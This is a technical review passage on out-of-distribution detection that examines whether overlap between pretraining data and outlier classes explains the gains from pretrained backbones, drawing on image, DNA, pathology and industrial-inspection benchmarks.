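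A dataset can overlap with ImageNet in style or in classes without overlapping in both. The iNaturalist plant images often used as outliers for ImageNet are sharp, ordinary photographs like ImageNet's, but they show species outside its 1,000 classes. Most CIFAR-10 classes occur in ImageNet, but CIFAR-10's images are tiny and blurred.

Shared classes could make outliers easier or harder to detect, depending on how pretraining arranged them. Suppose a detector accepts any picture whose feature vector lies within 23 degrees of the typical direction for cats. If pretraining with labels has gathered all foxes into a cluster 50 to 70 degrees away, the detector rejects every fox. If pretraining without labels has spread foxes evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, sorted by pose and background as much as by species, the detector accepts 23/90 of them, or about a quarter. A network that never saw a fox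 might place foxes right next to cats, where the detector would accept them, or give them odd features far from everything, where it would reject them.

Shared images could have the same effects more strongly, since a network can memorize where a particular picture belongs. Shared style could help because the network has well-developed features for pictures in that style. It could also hurt, because the detector can then distinguish an outlier only by its content.

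### Outlier classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues suggested in 2022 that ImageNet-21K pretraining helps detect CIFAR-100 images as outliers to CIFAR-10 partly because the pretraining labels cover many CIFAR-100 classes. To test the effect of such overlap, Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO, their set of 64 hand-checked outlier classes for ImageNet, into classes that ImageNet-21K covers and classes it doesn't. If the suggestion is right, pretraining should help more on the covered classes.

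Bitterwolf and colleagues used a ViT classifier for all 21,843 categories to help sort NINCO's 64 classes into groups of 9 and 55. The 9 are the classes without overlap, as the averages confirm. The pretrained ViT-B has a mean FPR95 of 31.7% on classes without overlap and 26.8% on classes with it. Weighting these means by 9 and 55 classes, respectively, gives 27.5%, which matches the model's average over all of NINCO. Swapping the group sizes would give 31.0%.

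This split uses a loose definition of overlap. Of the 64 NINCO classes, 35 come from a wildlife collection whose makers chose species that ImageNet-21K lacks. Only nine of the 64 count as having no overlap, so at least 26 of those 35 must count as overlapping. The Galápagos fur seal, for example, presumably overlaps because ImageNet-21K has a general "fur seal" category. The split is therefore a poor measure of shared images, and often ImageNet-21K doesn't include even the exact species.

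The table gives the mean FPR95 in percent with Mahalanobis distance for two architectures, each with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining.

| Network | NINCO classes | ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | No overlap | 56.6 | 31.7 | 24.9 |
| ViT-B | Overlap | 60.6 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | No overlap | 59.3 | 31.0 | 28.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Overlap | 66.8 | 52.6 | 14.2 |

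The extra gain from overlap is the difference between the two reductions. For the ViT it is 33.8 − 24.9 = +8.9 points, as the overlap explanation predicts. For ConvNeXt it is 14.2 − 28.3 = −14.1 points, so pretraining helped less on the kinds of object it had covered.

The same calculation is possible for seven architectures in the survey and for other scores. A positive number in the next table means that pretraining lowered FPR95 more on the overlapping classes.

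| Architecture | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | +4.8 | +8.9 | +7.7 |
| SwinV2-B | +14.8 | −20.6 | −9.3 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | +9.3 | −7.2 | −3.7 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | +4.9 | −6.5 | −1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | +5.6 | −14.1 | −1.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | +7.6 | −10.2 | +5.0 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | +0.5 | −4.6 | −1.4 |
| Mean | +6.8 | −7.8 | −0.6 |

With MSP, overlap seems to help every architecture. With Mahalanobis distance it seems to hurt all but one, and with the relative distance the average effect is close to zero. Such a consistent reversal suggests that something else is involved, although a real effect of overlap on the features could also differ between scores. Part of the reversal may come from the distortion caused by feature length, which is severe in SwinV2-B, the network with the most negative value in the table.

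The two groups of classes also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Seven networks were trained only on ImageNet, not ImageNet-21K, so overlap can't have affected them. For these networks, the nine classes were harder than the other 55 with MSP (average FPR95 of 72.5% against 68.9%) but easier with Mahalanobis distance (61.7% against 67.8%). Subtracting one group's reduction in FPR95 from the other's removes these differences only if, without overlap, pretraining would lower FPR95 by the same number of points on easy and hard classes.

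Nine classes is also a very small sample. For the pretrained ViT with Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 ranges from 0% on some classes to 98% on the fur seal, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. An average over nine such classes has a standard error of about 10 points, which is as large as most of the extra gains. If one of the nine classes changed from 90% to 10%, the average would fall by 8.9 points, which equals the ViT's extra gain. Bitterwolf and colleagues themselves advise caution with this split.

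The split is more informative about whether pretraining can help without overlap. On the nine classes outside ImageNet-21K, pretraining lowered FPR95 for all seven architectures with both distances. The average reduction was 21 points with Mahalanobis distance and 14 with the relative distance. On the other 55 classes, the average reduction with the relative distance was 13 points. Pretraining therefore probably doesn't need labels for an outlier's own category to produce a large gain. But ImageNet-21K may still contain categories closely related to the nine, and learning to recognize those could help nearly as much.

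Some of the survey's CLIP models share a starting checkpoint, which allows a tighter comparison. One version was fine-tuned directly on ImageNet. Another was first trained on the labels of ImageNet-12K, which leaves out the ImageNet-21K categories with few pictures. For the CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, this extra stage lowered FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance from 49.6% to 37.8% on the nine classes without overlap, but raised it slightly on the overlapping classes, from 53.2% to 55.0%. The original CLIP showed the same pattern. Some of the 55 classes may be missing from ImageNet-12K, but if labels helped mainly by teaching the outlier classes, the overlapping classes should have improved more.

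### Outliers that resemble the pretraining pictures

Before 2023, most tests of pretrained backbones used small, blurry outliers that looked nothing like the pretraining images. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported in 2019 that pretraining improves outlier detection, but they used only supervised pretraining, small datasets and full fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023), Miyai, Yu and colleagues chose outliers that resemble the pretraining data in class and style. A web service built on a pretrained backbone could well receive such images, since the backbone's training data also came from the web.

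All the main backbones that Miyai and colleagues used were pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, some with labels and some without. The outliers came from ImageNet's validation and test images. The networks had not trained on these images, but they had trained on others from the same classes. Miyai and colleagues removed outlier classes that also occur in the known data. One of their two outlier sets, ImageNet-30, draws on 30 ImageNet classes, and the other draws on 20.

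They froze each backbone, trained a linear layer on the known classes, and scored pictures with MSP. They also applied the kNN score directly to the frozen features. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. MoCo v2 is a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. BYOL, SwAV and iBOT, like DINO, train a network to give matching outputs for different views of a picture.

| Backbone | Pretraining | CIFAR-10, probe | ImageNet-30, probe | ImageNet-30, kNN |
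|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 73.88 | 79.98 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-50 | BYOL | 72.87 | 72.50 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-50 | SwAV | 73.28 | 71.67 | 100.00 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v2 | 69.22 | 49.23 | 100.00 |
| ViT-S | Labels | 75.68 | 89.54 | 100.00 |
| ViT-S | iBOT | 74.42 | 55.51 | 99.95 |
| ViT-S | DINO | 73.29 | 56.62 | 100.00 |

Against CIFAR-10 outliers, whether pretraining used labels made little difference. Against ImageNet outliers, the supervised ViT-S led DINO by 33 points, and MoCo v2 did no better than guessing. Accuracy on the known classes does not explain the gap, because iBOT classified CIFAR-100 better than the supervised ViT-S did (78.45% against 75.73%).

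Miyai and colleagues explain the gap in much the same way as the fox example. Pretraining with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a compact group, away from the regions that the linear layer assigns to CIFAR-100 classes. Pretraining without labels leaves the same pictures scattered, and some fall inside those regions. The explanation is plausible, but their figure illustrating it is a schematic drawing, not a plot of real features.

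Scattering also doesn't fit all of their results. With the energy score, which grows with the size of the classifier's outputs, the AUROC of MoCo v2 on ImageNet-30 fell to 34.94%, so the outliers usually scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 pictures. Random scattering should bring the AUROC closer to 50%. The outliers may score higher because pictures like the pretraining data produce longer feature vectors, and so larger outputs, than blurry CIFAR pictures do. The kNN score divides each feature vector by its length, which would remove this effect.

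### Sharpness as a rival explanation

The detector may have reached kNN scores near 100% with little need to recognize objects. Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 pixels wide to 224, so each original pixel covers the area of 49 pixels in the enlarged image. The ImageNet outliers began as much larger photographs, so a detector could separate them from the blurred CIFAR images by their sharpness.

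Their own results with blurred outliers support this suspicion. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the ResNet-50 backbones with kNN scored almost exactly 100% on the sharp images of ImageNet-30, but only 77% to 84% on CIFAR-100, whose images are as blurred as CIFAR-10's. The linear probe did better on CIFAR-100, at 85% to 88%. Mahalanobis distance, like kNN, scored 100% on ImageNet-30 but only 73% to 77% on CIFAR-100.

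Two other datasets used as known data consist of larger photographs, so sharpness is a weaker cue there. kNN scored between 96.2% and 98.6% on outliers from 20 ImageNet classes when the known data was Caltech-101, which contains pictures of everyday objects and animals. It scored 99.8% to 99.9% on ImageNet-30 when the known data was Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes. The Food-101 test is easy anyway, because plates of food look very different from most other objects.

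Caltech-101 is therefore the better guide to how much kNN helps. There, switching from the probe to kNN raised MoCo v2's AUROC by 11 points, from 85.4% to 96.4%. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and outliers from the same 20 classes, the improvement was 46 points. For the supervised ViT-S on Caltech-101, kNN and the probe performed equally well. So kNN makes better use of some self-supervised features, but sharpness probably accounts for much of its advantage on the CIFAR tests.

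Supervised pretraining's lead also shrinks with the probe. On Caltech-101, the supervised ViT-S beat DINO by 33 points without the probe and by about 4 points with it.

### The effect of labels for outlier classes

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of shared classes. Miyai and colleagues added two outlier sets, iNaturalist and the scene collection SUN, whose photographs look like ImageNet's but show none of its 1,000 classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, all three outlier sets are sharper than the known pictures, so sharpness can't easily explain differences between the outlier sets. The table gives AUROCs in percent for ResNet-50 backbones with a linear probe and MSP.

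| Pretraining on ImageNet | ImageNet-30 (classes seen) | iNaturalist (not seen) | SUN (not seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 95.77 | 87.31 | 89.85 |
| BYOL | 86.02 | 83.63 | 88.40 |
| SwAV | 81.05 | 87.45 | 88.69 |
| MoCo v2 | 69.39 | 73.79 | 78.69 |

The supervised backbone beats SwAV by 14.7 points on outliers from classes it learned in pretraining, but by only 1.2 points on SUN, and the two are level on iNaturalist. Its lead over MoCo v2 also roughly halves on the unseen classes. If labels simply produced better features, the lead should have been similar on all three outlier sets. This pattern fits the idea that labels give outlier classes their own clusters. It also suggests that pretraining on a class without labels may hurt detection, since SwAV and MoCo v2 did worst on the classes they had seen.

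This is the best evidence in these studies that shared classes affect detection, but the columns differ in more than whether the classes were seen. ImageNet-30 consists mostly of objects and animals, while the other sets show plants and scenes. Another limit is that the scores come from MSP rather than a distance. NINCO gave a similar result for MSP, where overlap appeared to help every supervised architecture, but not for the distances. Labels for the outlier classes may therefore improve a classifier's confidence scores more reliably than they improve distances.

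With CIFAR-10 as the known data and ImageNet-30 as the outliers, full fine-tuning cut the gap between MoCo v2 and the supervised network from 26 points to 4, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 backbones scored between 93.04% and 97.09%. Miyai and colleagues think that the networks lost pretrained information about the outliers. That could explain why the gap narrowed, but every backbone also improved. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning made the features fit the known classes better, so fewer outliers overlapped with them.

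CLIP did badly with a linear probe too. A CLIP ResNet-50 reached only 61.06% on ImageNet-30 with CIFAR-10 as the known data, against 95.77% for the supervised ResNet-50. Miyai and colleagues assume that CLIP's 400 million web pictures cover almost any natural photograph, so they count all their sharp outlier sets as overlapping with its pretraining data. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves no set without overlap for comparison, so the low scores could come from overlap or from some other property of CLIP's features. With kNN, the same model reached 98.87% on this test, where sharpness can again separate outliers from known images, but only 90.36% with Caltech-101 as the known data.

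Miyai and colleagues found that combining the classifier's outputs with the features, as ViM does, works best for practical use. ViM reached 95.09%, the kNN score 90.34% and MSP 84.63%, averaged over four ResNet-50 backbones with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-30 as outliers for CIFAR-10.

### When training outliers match test outliers

The effect of overlap is clearer in outlier exposure, where a classifier is trained on sample outliers and learns to assign them equal probability under each known class. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, asked why this method scores almost perfectly on small benchmarks but does poorly on larger ones.

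One study compared two sources of sample outliers for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 300,000 random images and the 15 million photographs of YFCC-15M. YFCC-15M gave a high average AUROC of 97.5% with MSP over six outlier sets, but it did not beat the smaller set. In plots of the features, the 300,000 images overlapped better with the test outliers, and the larger size of YFCC-15M did not make up for its weaker overlap.

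To measure the match, Wang and colleagues took each test outlier's feature vector $z_i$, scaled to length one, and averaged its distance to its $K$ nearest neighbors $a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,K}$ among the training outliers:

$$D=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(z_i,a_{i,k})$$

Here $n$ is the number of test outliers. Detection got worse as $D$ increased, on both small and large datasets. A second measure, which compares the two sets of features as whole distributions, gave the same result.

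On larger datasets, it was hard to find training outliers that matched the test outliers. With ImageNet as the known data, a ResNet-50 scored by maximum logit had an AUROC of 75.05% on SSB-hard without outlier exposure. Exposure to scene photographs raised this to 75.58%, while exposure to YFCC-15M lowered it to 72.55%. The harm was greater when the known classes were bird species and the test outliers were other, fairly distinct birds. AUROC then fell from 88.29% to 79.16% with the scene photographs and to 75.19% with YFCC-15M.

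The harm may come from overlap with the known classes as well as from a poor match. A general collection such as YFCC-15M surely contains dogs, cars and many other ImageNet classes. Treating all its pictures as outliers would teach the classifier to be unsure about objects it should recognize. This problem could grow with the number of known classes, which would help explain why the method works on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

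The results apply only partly to pretraining. In outlier exposure, the training objective treats the sample pictures as outliers, while in pretraining a truck is just another picture or category. Overlap in pretraining therefore can't directly lower the classifier's confidence on trucks and can affect detection only through the features. The experiments do show that the amount of extra data and its similarity to the test outliers are separate factors, and that similarity can matter more.

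### The experiment that would isolate overlap

A decisive test would compare versions of the same network pretrained on datasets that differ only in whether they contain the outlier classes. ImageNet is large enough for a first version. One could choose 100 of its 1,000 classes as the known data and two random groups of 100, A and B, as outliers. Network $N_A$ would be pretrained on group A and the remaining 700 classes, and network $N_B$ on group B and the same 700, so each would have about a million pretraining images from 800 classes. Both networks would then be given the same known data and tested on new images from groups A and B, so that no test image appears in the pretraining data.

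If $s_A(N)$ is the AUROC of network $N$ on group A, and $s_B(N)$ its AUROC on group B, the effect of shared classes is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(s_A(N_A)-s_A(N_B)\big)+\big(s_B(N_B)-s_B(N_A)\big)\Big]$$

Each group serves once as the familiar outliers and once as the unfamiliar ones, so a difference in difficulty between the groups cancels out. A difference in overall quality between the networks also cancels out. If $N_A$ scored 5 points higher on everything, the first bracket would rise by 5 and the second would fall by 5. The NINCO split doesn't control for either difference.

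Suppose $N_A$ scores 90% on group A and 84% on group B, while $N_B$ scores 86% on both. The effect of overlap is then (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points. If the same architecture scores 70% on both groups without pretraining, pretraining adds 18 points on familiar outliers and 15 on unfamiliar ones, so overlap would explain a sixth of the gain on familiar outliers. If the scores on unfamiliar outliers were instead 72%, overlap would explain nearly all of that gain.

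The experiment would need several repetitions with different random groups and starting points to distinguish a 3-point effect from chance. It should also compare several scores, since the apparent effect on NINCO changed sign between MSP and Mahalanobis distance. All the pictures would come from one source, so a detector could not identify the outliers by their sharpness.

Removing a class by its label leaves related content in the dataset. A dataset without the truck category still has trucks in the backgrounds of its street scenes, and a search of image captions would miss any truck they don't mention. The experimenters would have to check the images themselves, or at least a sample of them. They could also widen the removal in steps, taking out trucks first, then all road vehicles, then all vehicles. If detection of trucks got worse only at the later steps, the network would have been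 relying on related classes rather than on trucks. This kind of dependence on the pretraining data would be much more useful than dependence on trucks themselves, because a broad dataset contains relatives of many objects that nobody thought to include.

Running the experiment once with labels and once with a self-supervised method such as DINO would show whether the network needs a class's label or only needs to see the class. The results of Miyai and colleagues suggest that overlap might help with labels and hurt with self-supervision, at least with a linear probe. Using both a small and a large network would test the concern about DINOv3 that larger models may detect outliers better because they retain more about the outlier classes.

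Testing with photographs taken after a backbone's training data was collected rules out shared images without any retraining. It does not rule out shared classes, since a new photograph of a fox still shows a fox. Photographs of objects that did not exist when the data was collected would come closer to ruling out shared classes, but most new products look a lot like old ones, and a set made only of the exceptions would be small and unusual.

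## Results on data unlike web photographs

Most of the test outliers so far have been photographs of objects, animals or places, and a large web collection probably contains similar pictures. Stained tissue slides and DNA sequences are a better test because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include neither. If pretraining on ImageNet helps a network detect unfamiliar tissue, earlier exposure to the outliers can't be the reason. The test works only if the pretraining data contains nothing like the outliers, and some of the best-known results don't meet that condition.

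### Unseen bacteria

According to Fort and colleagues, 60% to 80% of the DNA sequences in a real bacterial sample can come from classes that nobody has studied. A 2019 benchmark imitates this by splitting classes of bacteria by date of discovery. The known data is 10 classes discovered before 2011, the validation outliers are 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test outliers are 60 others discovered later. Each input is a string of 250 letters.

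Fort and colleagues pretrained a small transformer by hiding 15% of the letters and training it to predict them. It got 48% right, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four letters. They then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known classes. Their main reported improvement, from 66% to 77% AUROC, is from MSP on an older convolutional network to Mahalanobis distance on the transformer. The table compares the networks using the same detection score, with results given as AUROC in percent.

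| Score | Convolutional network | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.84 | 73.53 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.75 | 77.49 |

Fort and colleagues pretrained the network on sequences from the known classes and added the unlabeled validation data to improve performance. By the benchmark's design, that validation data includes the 60 outlier classes from 2011 to 2016. Pretraining therefore included DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, though not from the 60 outlier classes in the test. Some of the later test bacteria may still be close relatives of the earlier ones. Fort and colleagues also used the validation outliers to decide which version of the trained network to keep.

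They did not test a transformer without pretraining, so part of the gain could come from the change in architecture. The result may also be fragile, since ordinary Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing on Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned DNA transformer.

A further analysis does favor better representations. Fort and colleagues computed the genetic distance from each test class to the nearest known class. More distant bacteria should be easier to detect, but detection performance did not correlate with genetic distance when they used Mahalanobis distance on the convolutional network. The correlation was positive with the pretrained transformer, so its features seem to reflect how closely bacteria are related. Detection was still far from practical, since catching 95% of the new bacteria would mean also flagging 68% of the known sequences.

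### ImageNet features on tissue slides

*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) reports a cleaner test, in which networks of the same architecture differed only in their pretraining. The test used two public datasets of stained tissue, one with nine types of colorectal tissue and one with eight types of breast tumor. The researchers held out a few classes as outliers, fine-tuned the networks on the rest, and repeated this with different held-out classes and ten random seeds each. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with Mahalanobis distance first and kNN second. Barlow Twins is a self-supervised method, like SwAV, and BiomedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles.

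| Network | Pretraining | Colorectal tissue | Breast tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 59.14 / 69.01 | 61.58 / 70.15 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.45 / 87.25 | 48.94 / 64.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Tissue slides, SwAV | 87.52 / 86.98 | 83.44 / 75.35 |
| ResNet-50 | Tissue slides, Barlow Twins | 87.79 / 92.08 | 80.79 / 74.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | None | 67.55 / 68.35 | 58.92 / 63.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.20 / 86.21 | 77.43 / 72.22 |
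| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 78.77 / 81.95 | 63.97 / 60.90 |
| ViT-B/16 | BiomedCLIP | 74.23 / 86.48 | 77.74 / 76.18 |

On colorectal tissue, ImageNet pretraining added 17 points to the ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance and 18 with kNN. The architecture was the same with and without pretraining, and ImageNet contains no microscope images of mucus or debris, so overlap can't explain the gain. The ViT gained about as much, but its evidence is slightly less clean because Oh and colleagues used a checkpoint trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet.

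Part of the gain from pretraining may come from faster learning rather than richer features. Oh and colleagues checked validation accuracy every 25 training steps and stopped after six checks without improvement. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached only 78.9% accuracy on the known colorectal classes, against 93.8% with ImageNet pretraining, and a longer run might have narrowed the gaps in both accuracy and detection. On the breast data, training evidently went wrong for the ImageNet ResNet-50, which reached only 43.8% accuracy, against 73.3% without pretraining. Its poor detection scores there are therefore weak evidence against ImageNet features.

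Pretraining on tissue slides raised the ResNet-50's Mahalanobis score on colorectal tissue by another 11 points. With kNN, the gain over ImageNet pretraining ranged from zero with SwAV to five points with Barlow Twins. These networks were pretrained on 19 million image patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which is public and includes colorectal and breast cancers. The patches almost certainly included the held-out kinds of tissue, though without labels. Specialized pretraining therefore reintroduces the overlap between pretraining data and novel classes that testing on a specialized domain was meant to avoid, and we can't tell how much of the extra 11 points depends on it.

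Pretraining on more relevant data didn't reliably improve detection. QuiltNet, a CLIP-style model trained on a million pairs of tissue images and text, did worse than the ImageNet ViT on both datasets with both distances. Oh and colleagues still recommend pathology pretraining as the safer choice, but conclude that it helps, "albeit unpredictably".

### Frozen general and medical backbones

Two later studies compared general and medical backbones without fine-tuning them. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) compared nine detectors on frozen CLIP-style models, then built a system to choose among them. One of their tests treated five types of colorectal tissue (including fat, muscle and tumor) as known, and debris, immune cells and mucus as outliers.

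With CLIP ViT-B/16, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 79.6% on tissue images. MSP reached only 29.9%, which means it usually ranked the outliers as more familiar than the known tissue. On ordinary photographs, with iNaturalist plants as outliers, the two scores reached 93.1% and 87.9%, respectively. General features therefore held enough information to detect most of the unfamiliar tissue, but only with the distance-based score.

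Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which has the same architecture, raised the best detector's AUROC from about 80% to 93.6%. Switching to the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 raised it only to 85.9%, so biomedical pretraining helped more than extra size here. However, the comparison uses only 500 test images, and picking the best detector requires knowing the outliers. It also partly conflicts with the results of Oh and colleagues on the same dataset, where BiomedCLIP had a lower Mahalanobis score than CLIP after fine-tuning. On gastric tissue from an unrelated source, Mahalanobis distance with CLIP ViT-B/16 scored only 53.5%.

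Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026), in *CANDOR*, covered many more backbones and kinds of medical image. They measured whether images with a finding, such as a tumor, lie closer to each other than to images without it. A nearest-neighbor detector depends on this, though they did not test novelty detection. For each image with the finding, they compared its average similarity to the five nearest images with the finding and to the five nearest without it, drawn from groups of equal size. The discordance rate is the share of these images that are closer to the neighbors without the finding. Features with no information about the finding would give 50%, and perfect neighborhoods would give 0%. The table shows the range for each kind of backbone, in percent.

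| Finding | Medical specialists | General backbones | Untrained ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor tissue | 2.7–6.3 | 6.6–9.0 | 11.7 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 9.9–18.7 | 16.1–19.8 | 24.4 |
| Malignant skin lesions | 18.7–20.2 | 19.5–25.1 | 37.3 |
| Twelve chest X-ray findings | 27.7–37.5 | 40.5–42.8 | 46.3 |
| Glaucoma | 43.1–48.1 | 49.3–54.8 | 46.1 |

Specialized pretraining clearly helped on chest X-rays and tumor tissue, but made little difference on skin. The general backbones did no better than chance on glaucoma. Linear classifiers trained on the same glaucoma features still reached AUROCs of 64% to 72%, so the features contain some information about the disease, but not in the directions that dominate cosine similarity.

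Model size didn't help on chest X-rays either. Four DINOv3 models spanning a 40-fold range of sizes had rates between 40.5% and 42.8%, although larger DINOv3 models had been much better at detecting the outliers in NINCO. A larger model's extra capacity may not be useful without pictures closer to the task.

The untrained network, with random weights, put only 11.7% of tumor images in the wrong neighborhood. Simple differences in color and texture must separate most of these images, so a high score on such a tissue benchmark needn't mean that a network has learned anything about tissue.

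*MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) tested only general backbones, a supervised ViT and DINOv3, and left medical ones to future work, so it does not supply the missing comparison between the two under distance scores. Its method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the features of known images, then applies Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. It averaged 86.0% over five tests, against 85.3% for length-normalized Mahalanobis distance on the features themselves.

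Their results are more useful for showing where general features fail. With a frozen ViT-S, the normalized distance reached 93.1% at telling children's chest X-rays from adults', but only 57.2% at detecting an unfamiliar group of skin lesions. MaRS raised the skin-lesion figure to 59.2%. The skin test was harder because it had only 1,535 training images, but a similar pattern appears in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks. A leading detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers was nearly perfect when both the content and the imaging conditions had changed, but did much worse when the images came from the same scanner and institution as the known data. A good average on medical tests can therefore mean that a detector is picking up differences between scanners more than differences between diseases.

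### Scratches, lesions and patch memories

Industrial inspection differs even more from recognizing new classes. A scratched metal nut belongs to the same class as an undamaged one, and most pretraining encourages a network to give the two nearly the same features. The defect may also cover so little of the image that it barely affects a feature vector describing the whole image.

Chest X-rays with small lesions pose the same problem. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured it directly by inserting tiny changes into X-rays, such as dots one or two pixels in radius, and training linear classifiers to find the altered images. With whole-image features from five transformers, AUROC was between 50.0% and 52.4%. Three of the five had been trained on medical images, so specialized pretraining did not solve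 the problem. Using features from only the patches that contained the change raised AUROC to nearly 100%, which shows that the networks had encoded the change but the whole-image summary had lost it. However, a real detector would have neither the location of the change nor the labeled examples used to train these classifiers.

A patch memory avoids both requirements by comparing every part of a picture with normal parts. The best-known version is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022). *AnomalyDINO* (2024) adapts the idea to DINOv2 features and to cases with only a few normal pictures. The basic procedure has four steps:

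1. A frozen backbone divides each normal picture into patches and produces a feature vector for each one. DINOv2 uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a picture 448 pixels wide and high gives 1,024 vectors.
2. The detector stores these vectors in a memory $M$. Ten normal pictures fill it with 10,240 vectors. PatchCore keeps only a representative subset to save time.
3. For every patch $p$ of a new picture, the detector finds the most similar stored patch and records the distance $d(p)=\min_{m\in M}\,(1-\cos(p,m))$.
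4. The detector combines the distances into one score. The version in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) averages the largest 1% of them.

Suppose normal patches have a distance of 0.05 and a scratch covers 10 of the 1,024 patches, each with a distance of 0.60. The average over all patches would rise only from 0.050 to 0.055, which normal variation could easily hide, but the average of the 10 largest distances would rise from 0.05 to 0.60. The individual distances also form a map that shows an inspector where the defect is.

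Overlap between pretraining and test data has a different meaning in defect detection. Web photographs contain plenty of scratches, but whether a scratch is a defect depends on the product, since old coins and brushed steel are normally scratched. The detector gets that information from its memory of normal patches. The backbone only has to give damaged and undamaged surfaces different local features, which it could learn from many kinds of picture.

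DINOv2's patch features were learned from natural images, but they also gave very competitive results on medical benchmarks in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Schulthess and Konukoglu, 2025). Because a memory bank becomes slow on large medical datasets, Schulthess and Konukoglu replaced it with cluster centers, which at least halved the computing time per test. *AD-DINOv3* (2025) uses DINOv3 features with extra training for anomaly detection, and does not use nearest neighbors. It averaged 84.5% AUROC on four medical datasets.

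Tissue is harder to inspect than manufactured parts. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* that stains vary, relevant structures range from single cells to whole regions, and there is often no clear boundary between normal and abnormal tissue. A memory broad enough to cover all normal tissue may therefore contain a close match for a lesion.

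Adapting the backbone can help. Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, adapted DINOv2 to slides of mouse liver by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The known data included healthy tissue and common kinds of damage, and the outliers were dying single cells and flaws in slide preparation. They computed a length-normalized Mahalanobis distance at every pixel, with a separate threshold for each class. This method classified only 0.11% of the outlier pixels as healthy, against 30% with MSP. It classified another 10.5% as a known kind of damage, which matters less when the aim is to avoid missing damage.

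Both scores used the same adapted backbone, so the comparison shows the benefit of the distance but not of the adaptation. A frozen DINOv2 or a pathology backbone might have performed as well. Adaptation can also have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain made it less sensitive to pictures from other domains.

### Selective results and unknown pretraining data

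Published comparisons probably make specialized backbones look better than they are. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* warns of bias when a pathology model's developers choose its test tasks, and of leakage when the test images come from institutions that also supplied training data. New detectors raise the same concern, because a method that fails on the datasets its developers chose is less likely to be published. The comparisons by Oh and colleagues and by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues are more trustworthy in this respect because they include disappointing results for specialized models.

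The contents of a large collection are also hard to establish. Oh and colleagues state that BiomedCLIP's training data includes no slides with the standard tissue stain. That would be surprising for 15 million figures from biomedical articles, where pictures of stained tissue are common. The colorectal dataset has been public since 2018, and Wisell and Sekeh obtained their copy from Kaggle, a site for sharing data, so any later web collection could include some of its images.

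Checking a sample of DINOv3's 1.7 billion pictures could not rule out overlap. If someone inspected 10,000 at random and found no stained tissue, the share could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level, or about 510,000 pictures, five times as many as the colorectal dataset contains. ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled pictures are much easier to check, so the gains on tissue from ImageNet pretraining are better evidence against overlap as the explanation than any result from DINOv3 or CLIP.
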